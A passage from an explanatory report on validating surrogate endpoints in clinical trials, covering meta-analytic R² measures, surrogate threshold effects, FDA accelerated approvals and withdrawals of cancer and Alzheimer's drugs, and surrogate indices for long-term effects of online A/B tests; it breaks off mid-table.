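Here αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and βᵢ is its effect on the true endpoint. *e* and *u* are the amounts by which a patient's results differ from the average for patients on the same treatment in the same trial. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between *e* and *u*, and it is high if patients with unusually good surrogate results also tend to have unusually good outcomes.

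Researchers then plot each trial as a point, with αᵢ on the horizontal axis and βᵢ on the vertical axis, and fit a line through the points. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts that effect exactly. When a new trial measures only the surrogate, researchers can use the line to predict the effect on the outcome and calculate a prediction interval.

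Unlike the Prentice criterion, this method doesn't require a significant treatment effect in any one trial, but the effects must differ between trials. If all the drugs worked equally well, the points would form a cluster with no clear line through it.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials with 1,194 patients who had advanced ovarian cancer. The trials compared two chemotherapy drugs with the same two plus a third, and the surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed. Four data points are too few for a regression, so the researchers split the two larger trials by treatment centre, which gave them 50 units of between 2 and 274 patients. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89.

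They also used the centres in the larger trials to predict the results of the two smaller ones. They predicted that the third drug would lengthen typical survival by about 19% in one trial and 11% in the other, and the observed figures were 15% and 3%. The predictions were in the right direction but imprecise, since both prediction intervals included the possibility of no effect. Using the surrogate would also have saved little time, because most patients died within a year of progression.

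The researchers reached the opposite verdict on the eye trial described in the previous section, concluding that vision at six months was a poor surrogate for vision at one year. Using 36 treatment centres as the units of analysis, they found a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level R² of 0.48. The tests based on a single trial had been inconclusive.

### When patients and trials disagree

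The two kinds of R² can differ greatly. Some patients with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery. If a pathologist finds no invasive cancer in the tissue removed, the patient has had a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Compared with patients who did not have a complete response, those who did had a hazard ratio of 0.44 (0.39 to 0.51) for a recurrence or other serious event. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (0 to 0.25), so drugs that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more recurrences.

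Patients with less dangerous tumours may do better on both measures whichever drug they take, and some drugs may have lethal side effects. The reason *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers most important is that doctors see the result of the surgery and may give stronger treatment to patients whose cancer hasn't disappeared. The group on the less effective drug gets more of this extra treatment and so may catch up. However, the extra treatment should also narrow the gap between patients with and without a complete response, so it can't by itself explain why that gap remained so large.

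Chance may also account for part of the low R². Suppose a complete response itself reduces a patient's risk to 0.44 times what it would otherwise be, and a new drug raises the share of patients who have one from 20% to 30%. Relative to a patient without a complete response, the average risk falls from 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 = 0.888 to 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.7 = 0.832, a hazard ratio of about 0.94. By the formula in the first section, a trial would need about 7,400 events to detect that reliably, but these trials averaged about 1,000 patients. The 12 points would therefore be widely scattered even if complete responses did prevent recurrences.

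Critics also objected that the analysis combined different types of breast cancer and very different treatments. These are fair reasons not to treat 0.03 as final. But they don't make complete response a useful surrogate, because even in the favourable calculation a large rise in the response rate implies only a small benefit.

### The surrogate threshold effect

One reason it is hard to say how high a trial-level R² needs to be is that R² can change a lot with the choice of trials. Burzykowski's *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints* lists the results of ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with 3,089 patients. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. An ordinary regression across the ten trials gives an R² of 0.93. In nine of them, the hazard ratio for death was between 0.65 and 1.02, but in the other, which had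 only 148 patients, it was 0.30. Without that trial, the R² falls to about 0.55 and the slope falls from 0.82 to 0.57.

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. At this threshold, the prediction interval for the effect on the true endpoint just excludes zero.

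In an invented set of cancer trials, suppose that the log hazard ratio for death is on average half the log hazard ratio for progression, and that the prediction has a standard error of 0.10. The 95% prediction interval for the log hazard ratio for death is then:

0.5 × ln(hazard ratio for progression) ± 1.96 × 0.10

We can predict a survival benefit only if the whole interval is below zero, so the first term must be below −0.196. This requires a log hazard ratio for progression below −0.392, or a hazard ratio below about 0.68.

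| Hazard ratio for progression | Predicted hazard ratio for death | 95% prediction interval | Can researchers predict a survival benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 to 1.05 | No |
| 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.68 to 1.00 | Borderline |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.94 | Yes |

A drug that cuts the rate of progression by a quarter might look impressive in its own trial, but it would not meet this threshold. If the prediction error were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the threshold would be 0.82, which is much easier to meet.

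This calculation assumes that the researchers know the new drug's effect on progression exactly. If they estimate it from a trial with 280 progressions, the log hazard ratio has a standard error of about 0.12. Half of that error carries over to the prediction, which raises the total standard error from 0.10 to about 0.117 and lowers the threshold from 0.68 to 0.63. Some surrogates have no usable threshold, as Lassere and colleagues found when they tried to predict deaths from the fall in blood pressure.

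Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, object that researchers may try many thresholds until one predicts survival by chance. That is a real danger if they search through cut-offs such as a gain of three, four or five months. The danger is smaller with Burzykowski and Buyse's threshold because it comes from a single fitted line and its prediction interval, though the threshold still depends on that line being right.

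### How chance can create an association

The points on the graph are estimates, and the same patients supply both coordinates of each point. If a treatment group happens to contain fewer people with aggressive disease, the treatment will look better on both the surrogate and the outcome. In another trial, the treatment group may happen to contain more of them, and the treatment will look worse on both. A series of ineffective treatments can therefore produce points that rise along a line.

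In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten cancer screening trials, with 20,000 people in each group. Screening had no effect on deaths or on the proposed surrogate, late-stage cancers, so the trials contained no information about whether preventing late-stage cancers prevents deaths. Yet an ordinary regression found a statistically significant association in 94% of the sets.

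Long and colleagues also proved that the errors in the two estimates are positively correlated whenever late-stage cancers are deadlier than early ones, as they nearly always are. Weighting the trials by size would not have helped in the simulations, because all the trials were the same size. Larger trials did help. In simulations where screening had various effects but the surrogate was worthless, the regression wrongly found an association 17% of the time with 20,000 people per group and 7% with 100,000, compared with an expected rate of 5%.

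An earlier analysis of ovarian cancer screening found a correlation of 0.99 between effects on late-stage cancers and effects on deaths across four comparisons, which seemed to strongly support counting late-stage cancers instead of deaths. Long and colleagues drew a region of uncertainty around each of the four points. Two of the regions were consistent with no effect on either late-stage cancers or deaths, and a third was consistent with no effect on deaths. The fourth comparison had only 27 cancer deaths. The high correlation is therefore very weak evidence for the surrogate.

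Statisticians can correct for this problem with models that separate real differences between trials from the errors within them. The correction can also strengthen an association, because errors that the two estimates don't share scatter the points and make the association look weaker than it is. In Burzykowski's ten colorectal trials, the correction raised the R² from 0.93 to 0.98.

These models need many trials, though. When Buyse and colleagues simulated trials whose true effects differed only a little, their software could fit the full model to 98% of datasets with 50 trials but only 44% of datasets with ten. In their ovarian cancer data, a simpler version of the model gave a trial-level R² of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.098. The ordinary regression gave about the same R² but a standard error of 0.017, which greatly understated the uncertainty.

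Researchers are still testing how well the method works for other kinds of data. In *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) use simulations to study surrogates with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a sensitive test can still find cancer cells after treatment for a blood cancer (minimal residual disease). They note that nobody had run a comprehensive simulation study of the method for such surrogates.

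### A surrogate that did well

Disease-free survival after surgery for colon cancer has some of the best evidence of any cancer surrogate. It measures the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. After surgeons remove the tumour, many patients have chemotherapy to kill any remaining cancer cells. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* describes a pooled analysis of 18 trials, which found that disease-free survival at three years was a valid surrogate for overall survival at five years. Kemp and Prasad report a trial-level R² of 0.9. Researchers later repeated the test on eight newer trials, and the surrogate remained valid.

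Disease-free survival probably works as a surrogate for overall survival because most recurrences happen within the first few years and often lead to death. Disease-free survival also counts deaths, so the two endpoints share some events, which makes some association inevitable.

The same surrogate did well in early HER2-positive breast cancer, in which tumour cells carry large amounts of a growth-promoting protein. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports a trial-level R² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) from eight trials with 21,480 patients, although the researchers left out one outlying trial. In these trials, it took about six years for 20% of patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. The surrogate could therefore roughly halve the length of a trial.

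### Why a new class of drug is different

Even a strong trial-level association describes only the kinds of treatment tested in the trials used to estimate it. Buyse and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment will follow the same pattern, and they say this assumption must rest mainly on biology.

Stijven and Gilbert explain that the method assumes the completed trials are a random sample from a population of possible trials, and its conclusions hold only for that population. They apply it to antibody levels as a surrogate for protection against COVID-19, where the population is every late-stage vaccine trial that could have taken place in 2020 and 2021. A trial of a vaccine with a new mechanism, or against a new variant of the virus, would fall outside that population. Their method can also combine several measurements into a prediction of the outcome, called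 a surrogate index, but it still relies on the same assumption.

A surrogate can also lose value because patients' later treatment changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, the ten older trials gave a corrected R² of 0.98 for progression-free survival. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* suggests that better treatments after progression weakened the link between progression and death. This is plausible, but some of the decline may not be real because the older figure depended heavily on one small trial.

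Even blood pressure, a validated surrogate, can miss a large difference between classes of drug. *Risk of hospitalized and non-hospitalized gastrointestinal bleeding in ALLHAT trial participants* describes the design of ALLHAT, which tested four blood pressure drugs in 42,418 people aged 55 or older with high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. Of these, 15,255 received chlorthalidone, a diuretic that makes the kidneys excrete salt and water, and 9,061 received doxazosin, which relaxes the blood vessels. The investigators stopped this comparison early, after an average of 3.2 years, because people on doxazosin were having more cardiovascular events.

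Doxazosin and chlorthalidone were about equally good at preventing heart attacks and deaths from coronary heart disease, the trial's combined primary outcome. But people on doxazosin had about twice the risk of heart failure, with a risk ratio of 2.04 (1.79 to 2.32), according to *Cardiovascular adverse effects of common non-oncologic medications*. Doxazosin lowered blood pressure slightly less than chlorthalidone did, but *Doxazosin GITS (gastrointestinal therapeutic system) is an actor to consider* describes the gap as too small to explain all of the extra heart failure. A rough calculation supports this. If heart failure follows the pattern that Adler and colleagues found for cardiovascular events in general, doubling the risk would take a gap of about 30 mm Hg.

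ALLHAT had no placebo group, so it can't show whether doxazosin causes heart failure or just prevents less of it than chlorthalidone does. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Individuals With Hypertension* reports that the trial's other two drugs, amlodipine and lisinopril, also led to more heart failure than chlorthalidone, which suggests that chlorthalidone is unusually good at preventing it. Some patients had also stopped taking a diuretic when they joined the trial, which may have revealed heart failure that the diuretic had kept under control. Doxazosin may also increase the volume of fluid in the blood, and doctors may have mistaken the swelling it can cause for heart failure. Whichever explanation is right, a regulator who looked only at blood pressure would have thought doxazosin and chlorthalidone were nearly equivalent.

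Researchers with trials from several classes of drug can check whether the line differs between classes. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* develops models for this. But the first drug in a new class, such as baxdrostat, has no earlier trials of that class to draw on.

### How strong cancer surrogates are

Most cancer surrogates have much weaker support than disease-free survival in colon cancer. Kemp and Prasad describe a systematic review of studies that tested whether effects on a surrogate correlate with effects on survival. The review covered 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival in a particular cancer setting. The correlation was low (R of 0.7 or less) for 34 of them, medium for 16, and high (0.85 or more) for 15. Even at a correlation of 0.7, the surrogate accounts for only 49% of the variation in the effect on survival.

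These categories are also fairly generous. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses the benefits of treatments, considers a surrogate proven only if the lower confidence limit of the correlation is at least 0.85. The review applied that cut-off to the estimate itself, so at most 15 of the 65 surrogates could pass the German test. Long and colleagues add that many of the underlying studies did not account for estimation error, so some of the correlations may be wrong.

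Missing trials make the correlations even less reliable. Only five of the 36 studies in the review tried to search exhaustively, including for unpublished work. Those five found 684 relevant trials but could get usable data from only 352. If companies are less likely to publish survival results when a drug improved the surrogate but not survival, the missing trials would be the ones that fit the correlation worst.

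Under newer guidelines, researchers should be more open about this evidence. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, published in 2024, says that validation should show both individual-level and trial-level associations. It criticises a protocol that justified using a measure of artery stiffness only by citing its correlation with cardiovascular disease. Agencies that decide whether health systems should pay for a treatment increasingly apply a similar standard. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted framework that ranks trial-level evidence above individual-level evidence, and both above biological plausibility.

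The FDA has often accepted cancer surrogates without trial-level evidence. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* (Chen, Haslam and Prasad, 2020) examined 64 approvals between 1992 and 2019 in which the agency relied on a surrogate for the first time in a given type of cancer. The surrogate's correlation with survival was undocumented for 39 of these approvals, poor for 10, medium for one, and high for only three. For the other 11, the results varied between studies. Of the 49 approvals with a poor or unknown correlation, 26 were regular approvals rather than accelerated ones.

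## What followed when drugs were approved on surrogates

Weak evidence for a surrogate matters less if someone later checks whether the drug helps patients and withdraws it if it doesn't. US law requires that check for only some drugs approved on surrogates.

### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, at the height of the AIDS epidemic, when many patients would have died before a survival trial could finish. The Institute for Progress traces the idea to Robert Temple, an FDA official who distinguished validated surrogates from "reasonably likely" ones in the 1980s.

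The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) sets out the current legal standard for accelerated approval. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition, and the agency must judge that its effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The agency also considers how severe and rare the condition is, and whether patients have other treatments. "Reasonably likely" has no numerical threshold. According to the Institute for Progress, FDA reviewers have mostly decided drug by drug and have rarely required a uniform level of statistical validation.

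A company that receives early approval must run a confirmatory trial, usually randomised, to find out whether the expected benefit is real. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) traces the power to withdraw for lack of due diligence back to the original regulations.

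In practice, some companies started their confirmatory trials late or let them stall. A company that is already selling a drug has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Patients also have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo once their own doctor can prescribe the drug. In late 2022 Congress responded with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* describes as part of the federal budget bill. It changed the rules in several ways:

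- The FDA may require the confirmatory trial to be underway before approval, or within a set time afterwards.
- It may set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date.
- Companies must report their progress about every 180 days.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug whose maker neglects the trial.

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA said it generally intends to use the first of these powers. It would count a trial as underway if the company had begun enrolling patients, set a reasonable completion date, and made enough progress to make that date believable. If recruitment would be especially hard once the drug was on sale, the agency might require full enrolment before approval. It would make exceptions for some very rare diseases and for trials that depend on a future event such as an outbreak. But RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports that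 the agency would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial of the clinical benefit were infeasible.

A company can avoid the recruitment problem by running the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, for whom the drug is not yet approved. It can also use a single trial, seeking accelerated approval based on an early analysis of the surrogate and then following the same patients until the clinical result is clear.

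Europe has a similar route, called conditional authorisation. Ayupova and colleagues explain that this authorisation lasts one year, and regulators must keep renewing it until the company supplies the missing evidence. In contrast, a US accelerated approval stays in force until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

### Ordinary approval on a surrogate

A company that gets ordinary approval on an accepted surrogate may never have to show the clinical benefit. The FDA calculated that 45% of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012 relied on validated surrogates, according to Ayupova and colleagues. Relying on blood pressure is defensible because many long trials have already linked it to strokes.

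The justification is much weaker in cancer. Kemp and Prasad describe a review of the FDA's approvals for 83 cancer uses between 2009 and 2014. All 25 accelerated approvals relied on surrogates, but so did 30 of the 58 ordinary ones. For half of those 30, nobody had published a study of whether effects on the surrogate tracked effects on survival. These drugs had permanent approval on evidence no better than that for many accelerated approvals, and their makers had no duty to run a confirmatory trial.

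### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab blocks a protein that tumours use to grow new blood vessels. In 2008 the FDA approved it for use with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel against metastatic breast cancer that doesn't make excess HER2, a growth protein. The approval relied on one randomised trial, in which adding bevacizumab extended progression-free survival by 5.9 months.

According to *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* (Schnog, Samson and colleagues, 2021), the later trials did not reproduce the size of the original gain in progression-free survival, and the drug caused substantially more side effects without improving overall survival or quality of life. The FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011.

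Part of the problem with bevacizumab was that its effect on the surrogate shrank in later trials, though the case is usually explained as the failure of a bad surrogate. When regulators act on a single trial with a striking result, chance has often inflated that result, and the next trial tends to show a smaller effect. An inflated first result would have made the survival forecast too optimistic even if the surrogate had predicted survival perfectly.

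Progression-free survival is also harder to measure accurately than death. Kemp and Prasad discuss a trial of everolimus, another breast cancer drug, which seemed to delay progression substantially but did not extend survival. Everolimus has harsh side effects, and patients who leave a trial because of them stop being counted before their cancer has visibly grown. If the frailest patients leave the treated group, the drug will look better than it is. In a reanalysis, Prasad and others found that the benefit could disappear under different assumptions about the patients who had left.

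Accelerated approval worked as its designers intended with bevacizumab, although it took three years. The effect on prescribing is less clear. The drug stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, and Schnog and colleagues found that a leading US guideline still listed it as an option for breast cancer in 2021.

### Other withdrawals

Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues (2022) report in *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* that olaratumab, a drug for advanced soft tissue sarcoma, extended progression-free survival by 2.5 months and overall survival by 11.8 months in a mid-stage trial. The larger confirmatory trial found no improvement in survival, and the drug came off the market in 2019. The early result was misleading even though the trial had measured survival itself, as happened with vesnarinone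 in heart failure. A confirmatory trial therefore checks both the surrogate and the results of a small early trial.

Atezolizumab is a more typical case. The FDA approved it in 2016 for advanced urinary tract cancer because it shrank tumours in a trial with no control group. A randomised trial then failed to show longer survival, and that use of the drug was withdrawn. Trapani and colleagues cite an estimate that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent $224 million between 2017 and 2019 on six cancer uses of four such drugs.

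The most disputed recent case is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. It removes some of the plaques of a protein called amyloid found in patients' brains. In 2021 the FDA granted it accelerated approval because the agency considered this reduction reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The Institute for Progress notes that several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three members of the FDA's advisory committee resigned in protest at the approval.

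Aducanumab's list price was $56,000 a year, and Alzheimer's is common enough that Medicare faced tens of billions of dollars in annual costs. Medicare restricted coverage without waiting for a confirmatory trial, which limited the drug's use. A congressional investigation criticised the approval, and aducanumab later left the market.

In 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug, based on the same surrogate, amyloid removal. Ayupova and colleagues report that full approval followed once confirmatory data were available. This supports the FDA's view that removing amyloid can accompany a clinical benefit, but it doesn't show that aducanumab worked. After several failures and one success, amyloid removal is still a poor guide to whether the next drug will work.

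Confirmatory trials can also uncover harm. IntuitionLabs, a commercial site, reports that Tazverik, a drug for lymphoma and a rare sarcoma, lost its approvals in June 2026 after a safety signal in its confirmatory trial. If so, doctors were already prescribing the drug when the problem emerged.

### How often the benefit appeared

Critics most often quote figures from a study of 54 cancer drug approvals, 36 of which the FDA had based on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 of the 36 drugs had extended survival in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to do so, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was unknown.

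Kemp and Prasad say these approvals took place from 2004 to 2008, while Schnog and colleagues say 2008 to 2012. The later dates are almost certainly right, because the study appeared in 2015 and a follow-up of 4.4 years fits approvals from around 2010 much better than from around 2006.

A drug that doesn't extend life might still make it more comfortable, so researchers looked for evidence on quality of life for the 18 drugs that had failed to extend survival. Kemp and Prasad report that one drug improved quality of life, six made no significant difference, two made it worse and four had mixed results. There was no evidence for the remaining five. Only one of the 18 had lost its approval by 2017.

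*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) is a much larger count, covering 392 cancer drug approvals between 2006 and January 2023.

| Basis of approval and later evidence | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved because the drug extended survival | 87 | 22% |
| Approved on a surrogate, later shown to extend survival | 38 | 10% |
| Approved on a surrogate, tested, no survival gain shown | 109 | 28% |
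| Approved on a surrogate, not yet tested for survival | 130 | 33% |
| Withdrawn | 28 | 7% |

About one in eight of the approvals on surrogates had led to a demonstrated survival gain. Of the 147 that researchers had tested for a survival gain, 38 (26%) had shown one. That is close to the 5 of 23 in the earlier study, so the record did not change much as the FDA approved more drugs. The counting rules were fairly generous, since one positive trial was enough even if others had failed. The two studies are not fully independent, because Vinay Prasad, a prominent critic of surrogates, worked on both.

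Of the 130 approvals in the untested row, 108 came from trials with no control group, in which every patient took the drug. Such a trial can show that a drug shrinks tumours, because tumours rarely shrink by themselves, but it can't show how long the patients would have lived without treatment.

The FDA also kept extending surrogates to new cancers. Chen and colleagues counted 194 approvals based on tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival between 1992 and 2019. In 64 of them, about one in three, the agency was using that surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer. Some first uses are unavoidable if surrogates are to be used at all, but the agency couldn't cite its own earlier decisions as support, and for most of these 64 there was no published correlation with survival either.

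By 2019, 50 of the 89 accelerated approvals in this group had been converted to ordinary approvals, 37 were still waiting and two had been withdrawn. Conversion does not necessarily mean that patients lived longer. Schnog and colleagues cite a study of 93 accelerated approvals for cancer between 1992 and 2017. The confirmatory trials for 19 of them measured the same surrogate as before, and those for another 20 measured a different surrogate. Only 19 reported longer survival, and the rest had not reported. A second trial on the same surrogate can reveal that the first result was inflated, as with bevacizumab, but it can't show whether the surrogate predicts survival.

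Surrogate trials also tend to report larger benefits than trials with patient-relevant outcomes, by more than 40% in a comparison cited by Ciani and colleagues. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* found a difference in the same direction for drugs the FDA had approved on surrogates, but it had only three later trials with patient-relevant outcomes to compare. It also describes a survey of 324 cardiovascular trials, in which those with a surrogate as the main outcome were more likely to report a positive result.

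These comparisons don't prove that surrogate trials give exaggerated results, because a drug may change a marker a lot and the outcome only a little, and the trials being compared often tested different treatments. Still, a doctor who assumes that a large effect on a surrogate means an equally large effect on health will usually expect too much.

### Why "no survival gain shown" is not "no benefit"

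Many of the trials were too small to show whether the drugs helped, so we cannot conclude that 109 of the approvals in the table were for useless drugs. Elbaz and colleagues found a median hazard ratio of 0.80 in the survival results that later became available for approvals based on randomised trials, and three-quarters of the results were 0.89 or lower. If the drugs had done nothing, about half the hazard ratios should have been above 1.

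A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.80 reliably, as calculated in the first section. The randomised trials behind these approvals typically had about 280 patients on the drug and 230 in the control group, so there would have been too few deaths even if every patient had died. Some of the drugs that "failed" therefore probably do extend life. The true average effect may be weaker than a hazard ratio of 0.80, because the researchers counted only published results and favoured positive trials.

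Later treatment can also hide a survival benefit. The FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) discusses crossover, in which patients in the control group may switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses. If the drug works, it then helps both groups, and the difference in survival shrinks. Companies offer crossover because it makes people more willing to join a trial, and because it is hard to refuse patients the drug when they have no other treatment.

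In slow-growing cancers, or those with very effective treatments, patients may live so long that a trial to show a survival gain becomes impractical. The absence of a survival result in such a disease is not evidence of failure.

But none of this shows that the drugs work. Patients need some positive reason to accept the side effects of a drug whose effect on survival is unknown, and the quality-of-life results above give them few. Many cancer drugs approved on surrogates probably have modest benefits that nobody has measured properly, and some probably have none.

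### The case for faster approval

HIV provides the best argument for approving drugs on surrogates. In the Concorde trial, CD4 counts improved without a matching clinical benefit. Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been a much better surrogate. Ayupova and colleagues describe a fall in viral load as a reliable predictor of slower progression and a lower risk of AIDS. Viral load probably works so well because the drugs stop the virus from multiplying, and the virus causes the disease. A surrogate is most trustworthy when the treatment affects the outcome only through it, and viral load comes close to that.

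Protease inhibitors, which made combination treatment for HIV highly effective, began reaching US patients through accelerated approval in the mid-1990s. AIDS was then killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, so many more people would have died with even a one-year delay. A regulator that required survival data for every drug would have avoided approving aducanumab but would also have delayed these treatments.

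The time saved is usually smaller in cancer. Schnog and colleagues cite an estimate that measuring progression-free survival instead of overall survival saves a median of about 11 months. Trapani and colleagues cite a study that suggests a larger saving, in which a third of the medicines gained their first approval at least four years before anyone published evidence on survival. But that gap includes any delay in starting or publishing the survival trial, so it overstates the time saved by using the surrogate.

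Surrogates don't always bring drugs to market sooner, because companies may use the time saved to test a drug at an earlier stage of disease. Kemp and Prasad compare two drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer. The makers of T-DM1 tested it in patients whose earlier treatment had stopped working, and showed longer survival about three and a half years after enrolment began. The makers of pertuzumab tested it in newly diagnosed metastatic disease, where deaths come later, and used progression-free survival as the endpoint. That took 40 months, almost as long, but gave them a larger market. The choice wasn't necessarily against those patients' interests, since they stood to gain from getting a good drug early in their illness.

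Suppose a surrogate saves 11 months. If the drug works, patients get it 11 months earlier. If it doesn't, they keep taking it until a confirmatory trial fails and someone acts on the result, which took about three years with bevacizumab. On those figures, patients take a useless drug for more than three times as long as the 11 months they gain with a useful one. Early approval can still be worthwhile if the useful drugs help much more than the useless ones harm, as was the case in HIV. Faster confirmatory trials would improve the balance of benefit and harm in every disease. The FDA puts the median time from accelerated approval to confirmed benefit in cancer at about three years and says it is falling, but that median excludes drugs whose benefit was never confirmed.

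Without surrogates, trials may not be possible for some diseases. Most rare inherited diseases affect fewer than one person in 10,000, so researchers may not find enough patients to compare survival. Prevention trials can draw on plenty of healthy people, but Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance* warns that showing a benefit in them could take decades, and few companies would pay for a trial that outlasts their patent.

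Defenders of surrogates also complain that regulators are cautious about the wrong ones. In the Duke institute's example, the rate of decline in kidney function predicts kidney failure very well across populations and treatments, but the FDA has accepted it only in selected settings. The agency widely uses progression-free survival in cancer, even though it is often a weak predictor.

In December 2025 the FDA formally qualified bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials, more than 12 years after researchers began the effort. The Institute for Progress points out that the necessary trial data already existed. Caution about bone density was reasonable after sodium fluoride, which made bones denser but weaker, but older surrogates don't have to pass a comparable test. The institute cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had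 published an analysis that pooled trials to compare effects on the surrogate with effects on patients, and only three had consistently strong support.

### The FDA's current position

In August 2025 the FDA proposed that companies design every randomised cancer trial to assess overall survival, even if the main endpoint is a surrogate. It did so because several cancer drugs had shrunk tumours or delayed progression but were toxic enough to shorten lives. Under the proposal, companies should plan the survival analysis in advance and keep following patients who stop treatment or switch drugs. The agency also said that survival should be the main endpoint whenever feasible.

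Where survival is not the main endpoint, the proposal treats it as a safety measure. Bishal Gyawali, a cancer researcher quoted in OncoDaily's *Draft Guidance on Overall Survival Assessment in Oncology Trials*, asked whether that is the right aim. A safety analysis checks for signs that patients are dying sooner, so a drug can pass it without the evidence of longer survival that an efficacy analysis would require.

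A trial also has to record many deaths before it can rule out harm. If it records 100 deaths and the estimated hazard ratio is exactly 1, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.68 to 1.48, so the drug could be raising the death rate by 40%. The FDA acknowledges that survival data based on few deaths are very uncertain.

The FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*, a list with entries up to May 2026, still shows both this proposal and the one on confirmatory trials as drafts. Meanwhile, in January 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on using a newer surrogate, minimal residual disease (cancer cells left after treatment), to support accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

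Recent decisions suggest that a good result on a surrogate does not guarantee approval. Choudhury's *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy* reports that in September 2026 the two companies, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo, withdrew their application for accelerated approval of ifinatamab deruxtecan, a lung cancer drug, after the FDA found their mid-stage data insufficient. BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC* reports that tumours had shrunk in 48.2% of patients. Safety may have been the obstacle, because the FDA had earlier paused the confirmatory trial after more deaths from lung inflammation than expected. The trial's progress probably was not the obstacle, since it was almost fully enrolled.

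In November the agency rejected ivonescimab, another lung cancer drug. Gardner (2026), in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, attributes the decision to the drug's initial failure to extend survival.

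## How online platforms predict long-term effects from short experiments

Technology companies have the same problem as drug regulators, on a much larger scale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. In each experiment, called an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns some users to a changed version of the product and compares them with users of the existing one. Most tests last two weeks or less, but companies want to know whether people will still be using or paying for the product many months later.

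Platforms record what every user does, so a company that keeps a test running can check whether the two-week result predicted the long-term effect. The few companies that have done this and published their results provide some of the best evidence on fast proxies outside medicine.

### How a surrogate index works

Probably the most common method is to combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. It comes from economists who study schooling and job training, and *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

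The method needs two sets of data. The experimental data record each person's treatment, their characteristics beforehand (*X*) and their short-term outcomes (*S*), but it is too early to know the long-term outcome (*Y*). The historical data cover other people and record *X*, *S* and *Y*, but not who received the treatment. The researchers then take three steps:

1. They use the historical data to estimate E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], the average long-term outcome among people with given short-term outcomes and characteristics. This is the surrogate index.
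2. They calculate the index for every person in the new experiment.
3. They subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the predicted long-term effect.

Suppose a school district tries smaller classes and wants to know how they will affect graduation. In a model fitted to data on past pupils, each extra point in maths adds 0.5 percentage points to the predicted chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading adds 0.8. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 1, the predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.8 percentage points.

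The prediction equals the true effect, apart from chance, if three assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it requires | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised treatment | The groups differ at the start only by chance, or only in ways the researchers can adjust for | People choose their own treatment |
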